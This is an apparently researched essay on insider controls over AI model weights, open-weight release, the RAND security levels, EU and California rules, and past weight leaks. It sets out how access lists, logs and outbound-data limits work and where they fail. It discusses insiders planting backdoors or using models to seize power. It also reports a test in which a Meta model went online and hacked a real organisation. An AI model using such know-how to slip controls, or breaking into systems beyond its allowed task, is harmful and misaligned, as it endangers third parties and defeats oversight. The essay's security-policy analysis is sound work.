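# Does publishing a model's weights make insider access controls irrelevant?

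## What open-weight release publishes and what insider controls protect

Training a large language model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers, such as Anthropic, keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others, such as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have put weights online for anyone to download. This is called open-weight release.

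Insider weight-access controls are the rules and technical limits on which employees, contractors and executives can read, copy, change or run a model's weights, together with the logs of what those people do. Developers employ people who could abuse their position whether or not they publish weights. Nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download, but whether a developer that publishes weights still needs these controls depends on exactly what it publishes and what the controls are for.

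### What a release contains

Training begins with weights that are close to random. In the first and largest run, the developer adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. Each checkpoint can run as a model in its own right, though early ones usually perform poorly. Further training, called post-training, then gives the model its skills as an assistant or agent and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Post-training also produces checkpoints, so a company that announces one model usually holds many versions of it.

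A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one so that it picks up much of the other's behaviour. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into versions small enough for a personal computer. A developer that does this can publish the small model and withhold the large one.

A developer can publish or withhold several parts of an AI system separately. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists the weights, code, datasets, documentation and licence among them. A typical open-weight release consists of the final weights, enough code to run them, some documentation and a licence. It usually omits the training data, the training code and most of the checkpoints. A fully open release includes these too, so that outsiders can retrace how the model was made. The size of the training data alone does not prevent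 such a release. The Pile, a public training dataset, takes up 1,346 gigabytes, which Solaiman and colleagues consider fairly easy to host.

The public gets none of these parts from a hosted model, only a way to send requests and receive answers. The developer can monitor the traffic, limit it and block users who misbehave, but it loses those powers over a model that people run on their own machines. Although anyone can download published weights, only some people can afford the hardware to do much with them. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000, even at reduced numerical precision.

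So "the developer has published its weights" is nearly always a statement about one version of one model.

### The RAND report

Most of the vocabulary for guarding weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, of what it would take to protect the most capable models from theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, including two specialists in insider threats. It focused on weights because they are so expensive to produce. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing, while running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Sella Nevo, who directed the study, added in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief also escapes the developer's monitoring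 and can train away the model's refusals.

RAND catalogued 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories that run from unpatched software to armed break-in. Five of the 38 work through people:

- bribery or persuasion of an employee;
- extortion;
- placing a trained agent as a job candidate;
- financial or legal leverage over the whole organisation;
- access that the organisation's own leaders approve.

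RAND points out that someone recruiting an insider can hide their identity. For example, a foreign agent can pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. The experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

The report then defines five security levels according to which attackers a system at each level should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

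| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some controls on insiders that enter here |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access for relevant groups only; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never laptops; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Caps on access lists; approval by two people; interfaces that resist copying |
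| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outbound data; hardware-isolated use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody touches the system alone; a fully disconnected network |

RAND's threat model includes insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system that has stopped at SL2. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Progress on insiders has been slow even at Anthropic, which takes the problem seriously. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's admission in February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had yet achieved.

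RAND offered the levels as a guide for calibration and explicitly not as a compliance standard, but developers have still borrowed from them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures based on the RAND report once its models become proficient in certain dangerous areas.

### How the controls work

The simplest control is a short access list. At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Nevo explained the reasoning with the example of a chief executive who has 50 employees and is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak the weights, though he doubted that any chief executive is that sure. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance that nobody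 leaks them is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. With 20 people, it is about two thirds. The calculation shows why trust in individuals is not enough when the list is long, although the 98 per cent is only illustrative and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently.

This was also one of the sharper disagreements among RAND's experts. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. To ease this conflict, RAND proposes giving more people restricted access so that fewer need full access.

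Logging records who accessed the weights and when. A log deters insiders only if they cannot alter it, so RAND recommends records that the system can add to but not edit, with hardware enforcing this at SL4. Because someone also has to read the logs, SL3 adds manual spot checks and software that flags unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in outgoing data.

RAND's scheme prevents insiders from acting alone by requiring at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. Making a full copy of the weights requires the consent of several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. SL4 adds a delay of about a day before a change to the code that handles weights takes effect. Without this delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

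Limits on outbound data rely on model weights being large files. In one of RAND's examples, an approved researcher may run any code on the weights but may take out only one gigabyte of results a month. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take that researcher more than 80 years, even using the whole allowance. RAND warns against relying on that figure, because a compressed copy still performs well and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to about eight years. Fifty such researchers acting together would need two months. Because the limit is much weaker against a group than against a lone thief, RAND pairs it with a cap on the number of accounts. Its experts argued heatedly over whether such limits can work at all without crippling legitimate research.

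Encrypted storage makes a copied file useless without its key, but ordinary computers must decrypt weights to use them, which leaves them exposed. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a sealed part of the processor. The key never leaves that part, which runs only code the developer has approved and outputs only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing is important, but in 2024 the technology for AI processors was not ready for full production use and did not withstand physical attack.

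These controls make some daily work harder. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals fails its SL3 conditions because it gives the researcher full access to the weights. Even so, it is now commonly assumed that developers use a moderate version of these controls. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) draws on published documents and staff presentations to describe a generic frontier developer that limits outbound data, uses hardware security keys and requires approval by several people for the most sensitive assets. This description reflects what companies say they do, and nobody has inspected them all to check.

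### Four jobs

These measures do four different jobs, and a single measure often does more than one of them.

RAND's report is about keeping a model's weights from being copied, which security specialists call confidentiality. The worry is that no one can recall a copy once it is outside the company.

**Keeping use under supervision** concerns insiders who use a model without copying its files. Developers typically run their best models internally for weeks or months before release. Delaney and colleagues put this period at about six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Staff may also have "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals. Delaney and colleagues therefore want developers to tell regulators how many people can query an internal model, how many can retrain it and how many can access its weights,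 with separate counts for versions with reduced safeguards. They also want developers to report whether they log every interaction.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and use it for their own ends, in the extreme case to seize political power. A coup has traditionally needed many willing people, any of whom could refuse or talk, but a sufficiently capable model might do much of their work. The group could use the model secretly inside the company, or copy the weights and run them elsewhere. Limits on copying hinder only the second. The obstacles to secret use inside the company are the access list and logs that someone outside the group reads.

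The scenario is hypothetical and depends on models much more capable than those of 2025. But it exposes a weakness in ordinary security practice, which assumes that management can be trusted, because an executive who controls the access list can add a name to it. RAND touches on this at SL4, where employees should have clear instructions for going outside the company, for instance to the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access that involves a senior official.

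Protecting integrity means **stopping unauthorised changes** to the weights and to the data and code that produce them. An insider might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, or might covertly train the model to serve one person's interests. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls the latter a secret loyalty, lists its sophisticated forms among the harder attacks to carry out, and includes executives among the people who might be tempted. Requiring approval from two people helps, as does regularly comparing running software with a trusted reference copy. RAND's report recommends such comparisons for the software that guards the weights and notes that developers could extend them to the rest of the system, but integrity was outside the report's scope.

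**Control over release** matters even to a developer that plans to publish a model's weights, because it still wants to choose which version to release and when, after whatever tests it thinks necessary. A leak permanently removes that choice. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral, both of which also publish weights.

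The dispute over open-weight developers is about which of these four jobs publication ends. RAND says that once a model is public, "there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it". This applies to the released model, but not to checkpoints and larger models that the developer has kept, or to what an insider did to the weights before release. It also doesn't cover the methods behind a model, which RAND treated separately in a 2026 report on algorithmic insights. The law is a further complication, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for its signatories to protect against insider threats. To argue that publication makes insider controls irrelevant, one has to show either that it ends all four jobs or that whatever remains is not worth the effort of guarding.

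## The case that publishing weights makes insider controls irrelevant

Guarding weights against one's own staff takes money and patience, so a developer that publishes its weights may wonder what those controls achieve. The full argument for dropping them has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Insider weight-access controls exist to stop insiders from copying a model, running it without supervision or using it without its safeguards.
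2. Anyone can download a published model, so an insider who copies it gains nothing that a stranger lacks.
3. Anyone can run a published model on their own computers, where the developer keeps no log, so an insider who runs it in secret does only what the public can do.
4. Outsiders can remove a published model's safeguards, so an insider who has a version without them holds no special power.
5. A developer that publishes weights has no other weights worth guarding.
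6. The controls slow research and take up the time of security staff.

Conclusion: a developer that publishes weights should not bother with insider weight-access controls.

Premises 2 to 4 describe a published model, but the conclusion describes a company, so someone can accept those premises and still reject the conclusion. Premise 5 connects the two. People can easily leave it unstated because the term "open-weight developer" suggests a company with nothing to hide, but such a company may publish only one or two of the many versions it holds. Premise 1 is incomplete too, because insiders can also alter a model before its release.

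### How well the premises hold up

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, and RAND's study of weight security accepts it. Once a model's weights are on a public website, nobody needs to bribe an employee to get them, and giving many employees access to them no longer risks a leak.

The evidence for premise 3 is also good. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain that whoever holds the weights can switch off any filters supplied with them, and nobody can monitor use centrally. They compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An OpenAI employee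 who ran gpt-oss-120b without a log would therefore be only one more unmonitored user among a very large number.

On premise 4, Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and they report that people have already published thousands of text models altered in this way. The premise is weaker where a developer has kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead of teaching the model to refuse. Several teams have greatly reduced what a model knows about biological weapons and similar risks by filtering its training data. One team's filter used less than 1 per cent of the model's training computation, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Where filtering works, outsiders have to put the missing knowledge back, which is harder than removing a refusal. If a developer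 publishes a filtered model and keeps an unfiltered one for its own research, an insider with access to the unfiltered model has something that the public lacks, and premise 4 fails for that developer.

The support for premise 6 is mostly anecdotal. In late 2023, Jason Clinton, the head of information security at Anthropic, which then had about 300 employees, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the one file that held Claude's weights. He added that researchers want to publish and make breakthroughs, and that his team has to help them do so while keeping the weights safe. RAND's experts, as noted earlier, argued about whether limits on outbound data would cripple research. These accounts show that the controls take effort and cause friction, but not how much research a company loses to them. The amount hardly matters for a file that anyone can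 download, since protecting it has no benefit to justify even a small loss. But it matters a great deal if the company also holds weights worth protecting, because then someone has to weigh the lost research against the risk.

That leaves premise 5, which Meta, one of the best-known publishers of weights, has denied. In March 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration was preparing a report on open-weight models, and Meta responded to its consultation. Meta argued at length for openness but wrote that not every model should be open. It said that publishing might make no business sense at first, or ever, and cited an estimate that training a single large language model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years. It had already withheld the weights of Audiobox, an audio generator that could help people impersonate someone's voice, and of a model that reconstructs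 images from brain activity. It also wanted developers to decide separately how open to make each part of a system, and thought they should share training data less routinely than weights. A company that makes these decisions separately for each model and each part will nearly always choose to keep something unpublished.

### "An illusion of security"

Some supporters of openness make a broader claim that does not need premise 5. They say guarding unreleased weights is futile, because the weights will get out or because equally good models are already available. In the same submission, Meta wrote, "Closed models also create an illusion of security." It cited leaks, security lapses and extraction attacks, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reproduce it. It added that when someone steals a closed model, only the developer knows enough to limit the harm, and that equally capable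 open models were generally available anyway. William Falcon, the chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks, since people know how to train models and the weights that are already out "cannot be stopped".

If this argument is right, insider controls are pointless at every AI company, including those that have never published any weights. But the argument combines two claims that need separate answers.

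One claim is that equally good models are already free to download. This extends premise 2 from the published file to any file that is no better than it. The extension is fair, but it doesn't apply to a model that is better than everything available for download. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 that put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Clinton agreed with the open-source advocates that the open models of 2023 did not pose the risks that most worried Anthropic, but he was concerned about the more capable models still to come.

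The other claim is that the weights will leak whatever the company does. The weights of Meta's first Llama model did leak, in March 2023. But a shorter access list still makes a leak less likely, and a company that cannot keep out the most capable states can still stop a resentful employee from walking out with a hard drive. Meta itself advised against relying on secrecy "as the only means of safety and security", and a company can follow that advice while still guarding its weights.

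A related idea comes from ordinary software. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that security usually comes from being open, because anyone can look for faults, and that experts regard "security by obscurity" as bad practice. Heather Frase of Georgetown University replied in the same article that a fault in open-source software mostly harms the people who installed it, while a misused model harms third parties, such as the victims of a scam that uses a faked voice or face. Avoiding obscurity also means only that engineers shouldn't depend on hiding how a system works. Cryptographers who publish their algorithms still keep their keys secret, and a company can likewise describe its access controls publicly while limiting who may copy the weights.

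### Publication as a check on power

The other broad version of the argument is about who holds the power a model gives. Casper and colleagues say that people can use open-weight models without centralised control, and that this is key to benefits such as "decentralization of power". A Stanford University policy brief quoted by VentureBeat similarly credited open models with "combatting market concentration", and found "quite limited" evidence that they add risk compared with closed models or older technologies.

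Neither passage is about insiders, but the argument extends naturally to them. The executive in *AI Behind Closed Doors* can secretly use the company's next model to seize power because outsiders don't have it. If the company publishes the model, the executive's rivals, the press and the government have it too. Publication could work even where ordinary controls fail, because an executive who can overrule the access list cannot take the model back from everyone who has downloaded it.

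This is a serious point in favour of openness, but publishing weights is a flawed replacement for insider controls because executives decide whether and when the company publishes. Executives who want a model for themselves can use it during the weeks or months before release, or cancel the release. The check depends on the people it is supposed to restrain, unless a law or a contract obliges the company to publish.

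Publication also spreads the weights but not the hardware needed to run them. A group inside a large AI company with many thousands of processors could run far more copies of a published model than almost anyone outside the company. Market concentration depends on how many companies compete, and a market can have many competitors even if three people control the best model at each one.

### What the rules require

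Governments have had to decide whether a company that publishes a model's weights must still guard them. The main texts apply the duty to specific weights rather than to the company as a whole, so a developer that publishes one model still has duties for its others.

The earliest of them is a list of voluntary promises that the US government obtained in July 2023. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the seven companies that made them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the third promise as investing in safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from insiders. Companies were to give access only to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats and keep the weights in a secure environment to reduce the risk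 of "unsanctioned release". The promise covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others released by then. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in the same month. This was consistent with the promise, which did not cover published weights, and Meta did not claim that Llama 2 would be its last model.

California's law SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses almost the same language. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, these developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets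 no minimum level of security.

SB 53 defines "model weight" but not "unreleased", which could make it unclear whether the clause covers the weights of a model that customers use through a hosted service. The company has released the model as a product but kept its weights private. The natural reading is that the clause covers them, because "unreleased" describes the weights.

So California accepts premise 2, but little else in the argument. Its clause on weight security leaves out published weights, but other duties continue after publication. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of any model above the computing threshold, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment. Developers must also report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, if somebody is injured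 or killed as a result, and this duty is not limited to unreleased weights. The law makes no exception for models weaker than one already available for download. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes only information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a dangerous answer by arguing that a free model would have given it too.

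### The European exemption

The EU comes closer to accepting the argument. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced ones, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect for new models in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces its text. Zacherl was one of the experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter, and they assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

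Commitment 6 of that chapter is about security. Signatories have to name the attackers that they intend to stop, and the list must include insiders. Appendix 4 then sets out measures, though a company may substitute others that achieve the same aims. Several of them concern insiders directly:

- a register of every place where the company stores a copy of the weights, with an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device;
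- a check at least every six months of who and what has permission to reach the weights;
- a limit on how many people can reach them through channels that lack protection against copying;
- background checks on staff who can read or change the weights, or might reasonably become able to;
- periodic tests of employees' integrity.

The appendix also calls for checking the training data for tampering. Its sections on storage and access apply to "unreleased model parameters", the Code's term for unreleased weights.

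Two sentences in Commitment 6 limit these duties. One ends the duties for a model once its parameters are "publicly available for download or securely deleted", so the EU fully accepts the narrow form of the argument. The other exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model people can download. This goes beyond the narrow argument, because a developer that keeps all its weights private may stop guarding an old model under Commitment 6 once someone else publishes a more capable one.

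The exemption makes sense because Commitment 6 exists to limit systemic risk, and a thief who steals a model can do little more with it than with a stronger model that is free to download. The exemption doesn't depend on a model's commercial value, so a company may still want to protect an exempt model as a trade secret. The exemption also covers only security. Commitment 5, on safety measures, still applies, and one of its examples is withholding the parameters at first. A company that follows the Code therefore has to judge the risk of publishing before it publishes, even though the model will be exempt from Commitment 6 afterwards.

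Some important publishers of weights have not signed the Code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists several companies that have published some weights among its signatories, including Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and IBM. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 6. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list in September 2026. Kroet (2025) reports that Meta refused because it thought that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the AI Act if they offer such models in the EU, but they have to show it by other means. They have not promised to follow Appendix 4, and they cannot simply rely on its exemption.

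### One firm and three models

Suppose a large firm has signed the Code and has three models, each trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose also that a single score could measure capability, which is a considerable simplification. The firm has published a model that scores 60 and is testing an unreleased successor that scores 75. For internal work, it uses a model that scores 40, which it has never published. The best model anyone else has put online scores 50.

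| Model | Score | EU Code, Commitment 6 | California's clause on unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 60 | Applied until publication | Applied until publication |
| Unreleased successor | 75 | Applies | Applies |
| Weaker internal model | 40 | Exempt | Applies |

Before its release, the published model was better than anything available for download, so the firm had to guard it against its own staff. That duty ended when the firm published the weights. The successor is better than every downloadable model, including the firm's own, so it needs the full set of protections regardless of the firm's record of openness.

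The successor could lose its protection without the firm doing anything. If a competitor published a model that scores 80, the successor would become exempt the same day. A firm that relies on the exemption therefore has to compare each model that others publish with its own unreleased models.

The internal model is exempt because it scores 40 and the public can download a model that scores 60. It was already exempt before the firm published anything, because the other developer's model scores 50. The clause still covers it in California, where the law sets a threshold for computing power regardless of how other models score.

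The example becomes harder without the single score. The internal model might be poor at most things but better than any model online at finding security flaws in software, because the firm trained it to do that. Commitment 6 provides no test for whether such a model's capabilities are "inferior". Elsewhere, the Code says that for one model to count as at least as safe as another, it must score no higher on measures of general ability and of each specific risk. By that standard, the internal model would fail and would need guarding. This seems the better reading, because the Code asks signatories to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, which is to limit systemic risk. But a firm that wanted to save money could argue that the model's capabilities are inferior and that it needs no guarding.

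A version of the published model without its refusals is another awkward case. It also scores 60, the same as the published model, so it is not inferior. The firm has never put this version's weights online. Read literally, Commitment 6 may still require the firm to guard it, although premise 4 implies that outsiders could make much the same thing themselves.

### Where the argument succeeds

For this firm, the argument holds for one of its many files. Once the model that scores 60 is online, the firm gains nothing by limiting which employees may copy it, requiring two signatures for a copy or encrypting stored copies. This is permanent, because nobody can recall published weights.

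Relaxing insider controls on published weights may save a developer little work. The employees who work on the published model probably work on its successor too, often on the same servers, and the Code's background checks cover anyone who might reasonably gain access to unreleased weights. Separating the published weights from the others so that the rules could be relaxed for them would also take work. A developer that trained a single model, published it and deleted everything else would save much more.

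The argument also doesn't cover everything that insiders might do with the published model. An employee who runs it on the firm's own processors has far more computing power than most people who download it, so the firm still has a reason to log what runs there. An employee who can replace the file on the download page could harm everyone who trusts it. Before publication, the firm also had the same reasons as any closed developer to prevent a leak. The argument does establish that controls on copying the published version serve no purpose after publication.

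## Unreleased weights: checkpoints, internal versions and larger models

Meta's Llama 3.1 shows how unpublished weights accumulate even when a developer publishes a model. Meta released it in July 2024 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the AI blogger Zvi went through the 92-page document that Meta published alongside it. People could download a base model, which has had only the first large training run, and an "Instruct" version, which has also had six rounds of post-training. Each round produces at least one intermediate version. Meta also trained a "multilingual expert" on data that was 90 per cent multilingual and used it in making the final model, but did not publish it. Zvi wondered whether it had no use outside Meta or whether Meta did not want to give it away.

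Premise 5 of the argument for dropping insider controls was that a developer that publishes weights has no other weights worth guarding. Most of the files from those six rounds fit the premise, since each is probably a slightly worse copy of something anyone can download. The premise is hard to defend when the developer has a model it has not yet released, an internal version that can do things the public version can't, or a larger model that it never publishes.

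### Models that are not out yet

An employee who copies the last checkpoint before a release takes essentially the finished model. A leak can matter even if the developer plans to publish that model a month later, because the developer may still find a reason to postpone or cancel the release, most obviously in its safety tests. Zvi argued that testers should work with a version that has no safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. If testers found in the last week that the model gives real help with cyberattacks, the developer could withhold the weights, unless an employee had already put them on a file-sharing network. In that case, it could do little except warn people.

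Besides the two leaks that RAND counted, at Meta and Mistral, there was apparently a third.

In February 2023, Meta announced the original LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, researchers at universities, governments, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, which Meta granted case by case under a noncommercial licence. Within days, someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, that let anyone download the files through BitTorrent, which transfers files directly between users' computers. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that, as far as he understood, a single person who had the weights decided to publish them. He added that Meta had been giving the model to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to open it up anyway.

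Meta asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a copy, but this did not affect copies on private computers. It also defended its approach to release, but acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution called the result of the leak "the worst place of all", because most of the public still lacked the model while any malicious person who looked for it could find it.

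Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta that June (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model through an interface or in a restricted environment on Meta's own computers instead of sending them the files. RAND later proposed something similar for a developer's own staff. The senators also complained that LLaMA would write a scammer's note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. Meta had shared a research model that refused few requests, on the understanding that researchers would be the ones using it, but after the leak other people could use it too.

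Zvi described the leak as the "100% inevitable result of their release strategy". In his view, Meta had in effect decided to publish the files when it sent them to so many people, whatever its licence said. Some people instead describe the leak as a lucky accident. The investor Jared Friedman said that Meta's open-weight strategy began with it, which Zvi called nonsense.

Mistral lost control of a model through a customer. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He said it was an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's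 Llama 2 and had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had quantised the leaked copy, storing its weights at lower precision so that it would run on weaker computers. The copy also had a watermark, which may help a company trace a leak but doesn't prevent anyone from using the model.

According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the leaked model equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most of the early tests that users ran. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold as a service. The tests were informal, but they suggest that a compressed copy of a model about four months old was at least as good as any model Mistral had published. They also support RAND's warning that compressed weights still perform well.

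Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but he did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. In the long discussion named after his comment, Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, one user reported running the model on a rented server that cost $30 a month. Many others urged Mistral to publish the full-precision weights too, now that the model had leaked. One commenter objected angrily that this was a stolen early-access model that might have serious faults, and that Mistral must have had a reason for not releasing it. Others told him to accept that they had won. The episode seems to have improved Mistral's reputation, but it also led to public demands that the company release more weights, when it had not chosen to release the first ones.

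The third case is less clear. Copies of the largest Llama 3.1 model seem to have circulated about a day before Meta released it on 23 July 2024. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, a newsletter from release day, said the model had "allegedly" leaked through Hugging Face and then appeared on 4chan, and put its size at almost 820 gigabytes. Wallstreetcn's *Meta's Llama-3.1-405B leaked, available for download, outperforming GPT-4o!* (2024) gave about 764. Both figures probably describe the same file, because 764 gigabytes in the binary units that many computers display equals about 820 in decimal units. That is also about the right size for the complete model, since 405 billion weights at two bytes each take up 810 gigabytes.

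It is uncertain how the file leaked. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* attributes the leak to the owner of a Hugging Face page who apparently failed to make it private in time. Wallstreetcn wondered whether Meta had leaked the model on purpose. These accounts are second-hand, and none identifies the owner of the page. Either way, Meta lost very little, because at the download speed Wallstreetcn mentions, about 14 megabytes a second, the file would have taken 16 hours to download, by which time the official release was close.

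There is no proof in any of these cases that the developer's own staff leaked the model. Approved outsiders had LLaMA, a customer had miqu, and the source of the Llama 3.1 file is unknown. Nevo did not regard LLaMA or miqu as the kind of theft that worried him, because neither company had treated the weights as something to secure. The cases are therefore good evidence that unreleased weights leak when many people hold copies, but weak evidence about how often employees steal them. They also suggest that a developer's access list includes people it does not employ. Willison (2025) noted in *Medium is the new large* that Mistral kept the weights of its Medium 3 model closed but let customers run it on their own machines if they had at least four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models). Mistral cannot vet those customers' employees as it vets its own staff.

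### Twenty-three days in October

The period between finishing a model and publishing it can be short. Mistral opened a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that it published them on 29 October. For 23 days, paying customers could send requests to the model but not download it. The weights had been private for longer than that, since Mistral must have had a working model before the preview opened.

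A preview of this kind is a trial in which the developer can still correct the model, or switch it off, if customers find a serious fault before the weights are published. If someone had leaked the weights on the first day, Mistral would have lost those 23 days of testing before release.

It is harder to judge what a thief would have gained. The model has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral says it scores higher than any other Western open-weight model on a general index of ability, but lower than some Chinese ones. A thief who wanted general ability could have downloaded a stronger Chinese model instead, which is the situation the EU Code's exemption for inferior models is meant for. But Mistral designed the model with an emphasis on cybersecurity and conceded that it could make real attacks easier. A general index doesn't show whether the Chinese models were also better at cybersecurity.

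### Versions for internal use

Some versions of a model never go through a release process because the developer made them for a particular job. For example, helpful-only versions may let staff test for dangerous abilities without refusals.

Once the model is public, premise 4 applies, and a version without safety training is worth almost nothing to a thief. Zvi quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade, a research group that studies AI risks, as saying that his team could strip the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in minutes for $0.50. Meta also published the base model of Llama 3.1, so anyone who wanted a version without the later safety training could download it.

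To match a version with extra skills, an outsider has to reproduce training instead of undoing it. Mistral says that the public Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks. It also gives selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, access to a specialised variant. If that variant merely refuses less often, anyone with the public weights could probably produce something similar cheaply. If its abilities come from further training on security work, they would need comparable data and people who know how to use it. A developer can keep such a variant private for as long as it likes, even after publishing the main model.

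The most valuable internal versions are those of models whose weights are entirely private, because outsiders have no weights from which to remove the refusals. Meta now has a line of such models, which began with Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as a pivot away from open weights. On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed an incident caused by a later version, Muse Spark 1.1. Two days later, Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, described what was known in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. An outside company, Irregular, was testing the model's hacking skills with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden data. Because of a misconfiguration, Irregular had not blocked the internet connection. The model went online, exploited a security flaw and broke into the systems of a real organisation that had no part in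 the test.

Blunt Rochester asked Meta how the safety controls on models it uses internally differ from those on models it offers the public. She also asked what criteria Meta uses to decide whether to run a model that refuses fewer cyber tasks, and who at Meta may approve this. She further asked whether Meta's staff had watched the tests live and what instructions the model had received. She gave Meta until 7 September to reply. Her questions presuppose that Meta sometimes weakens a model's safeguards for tests, and suggest that it may have done so in this case, but they do not establish either point.

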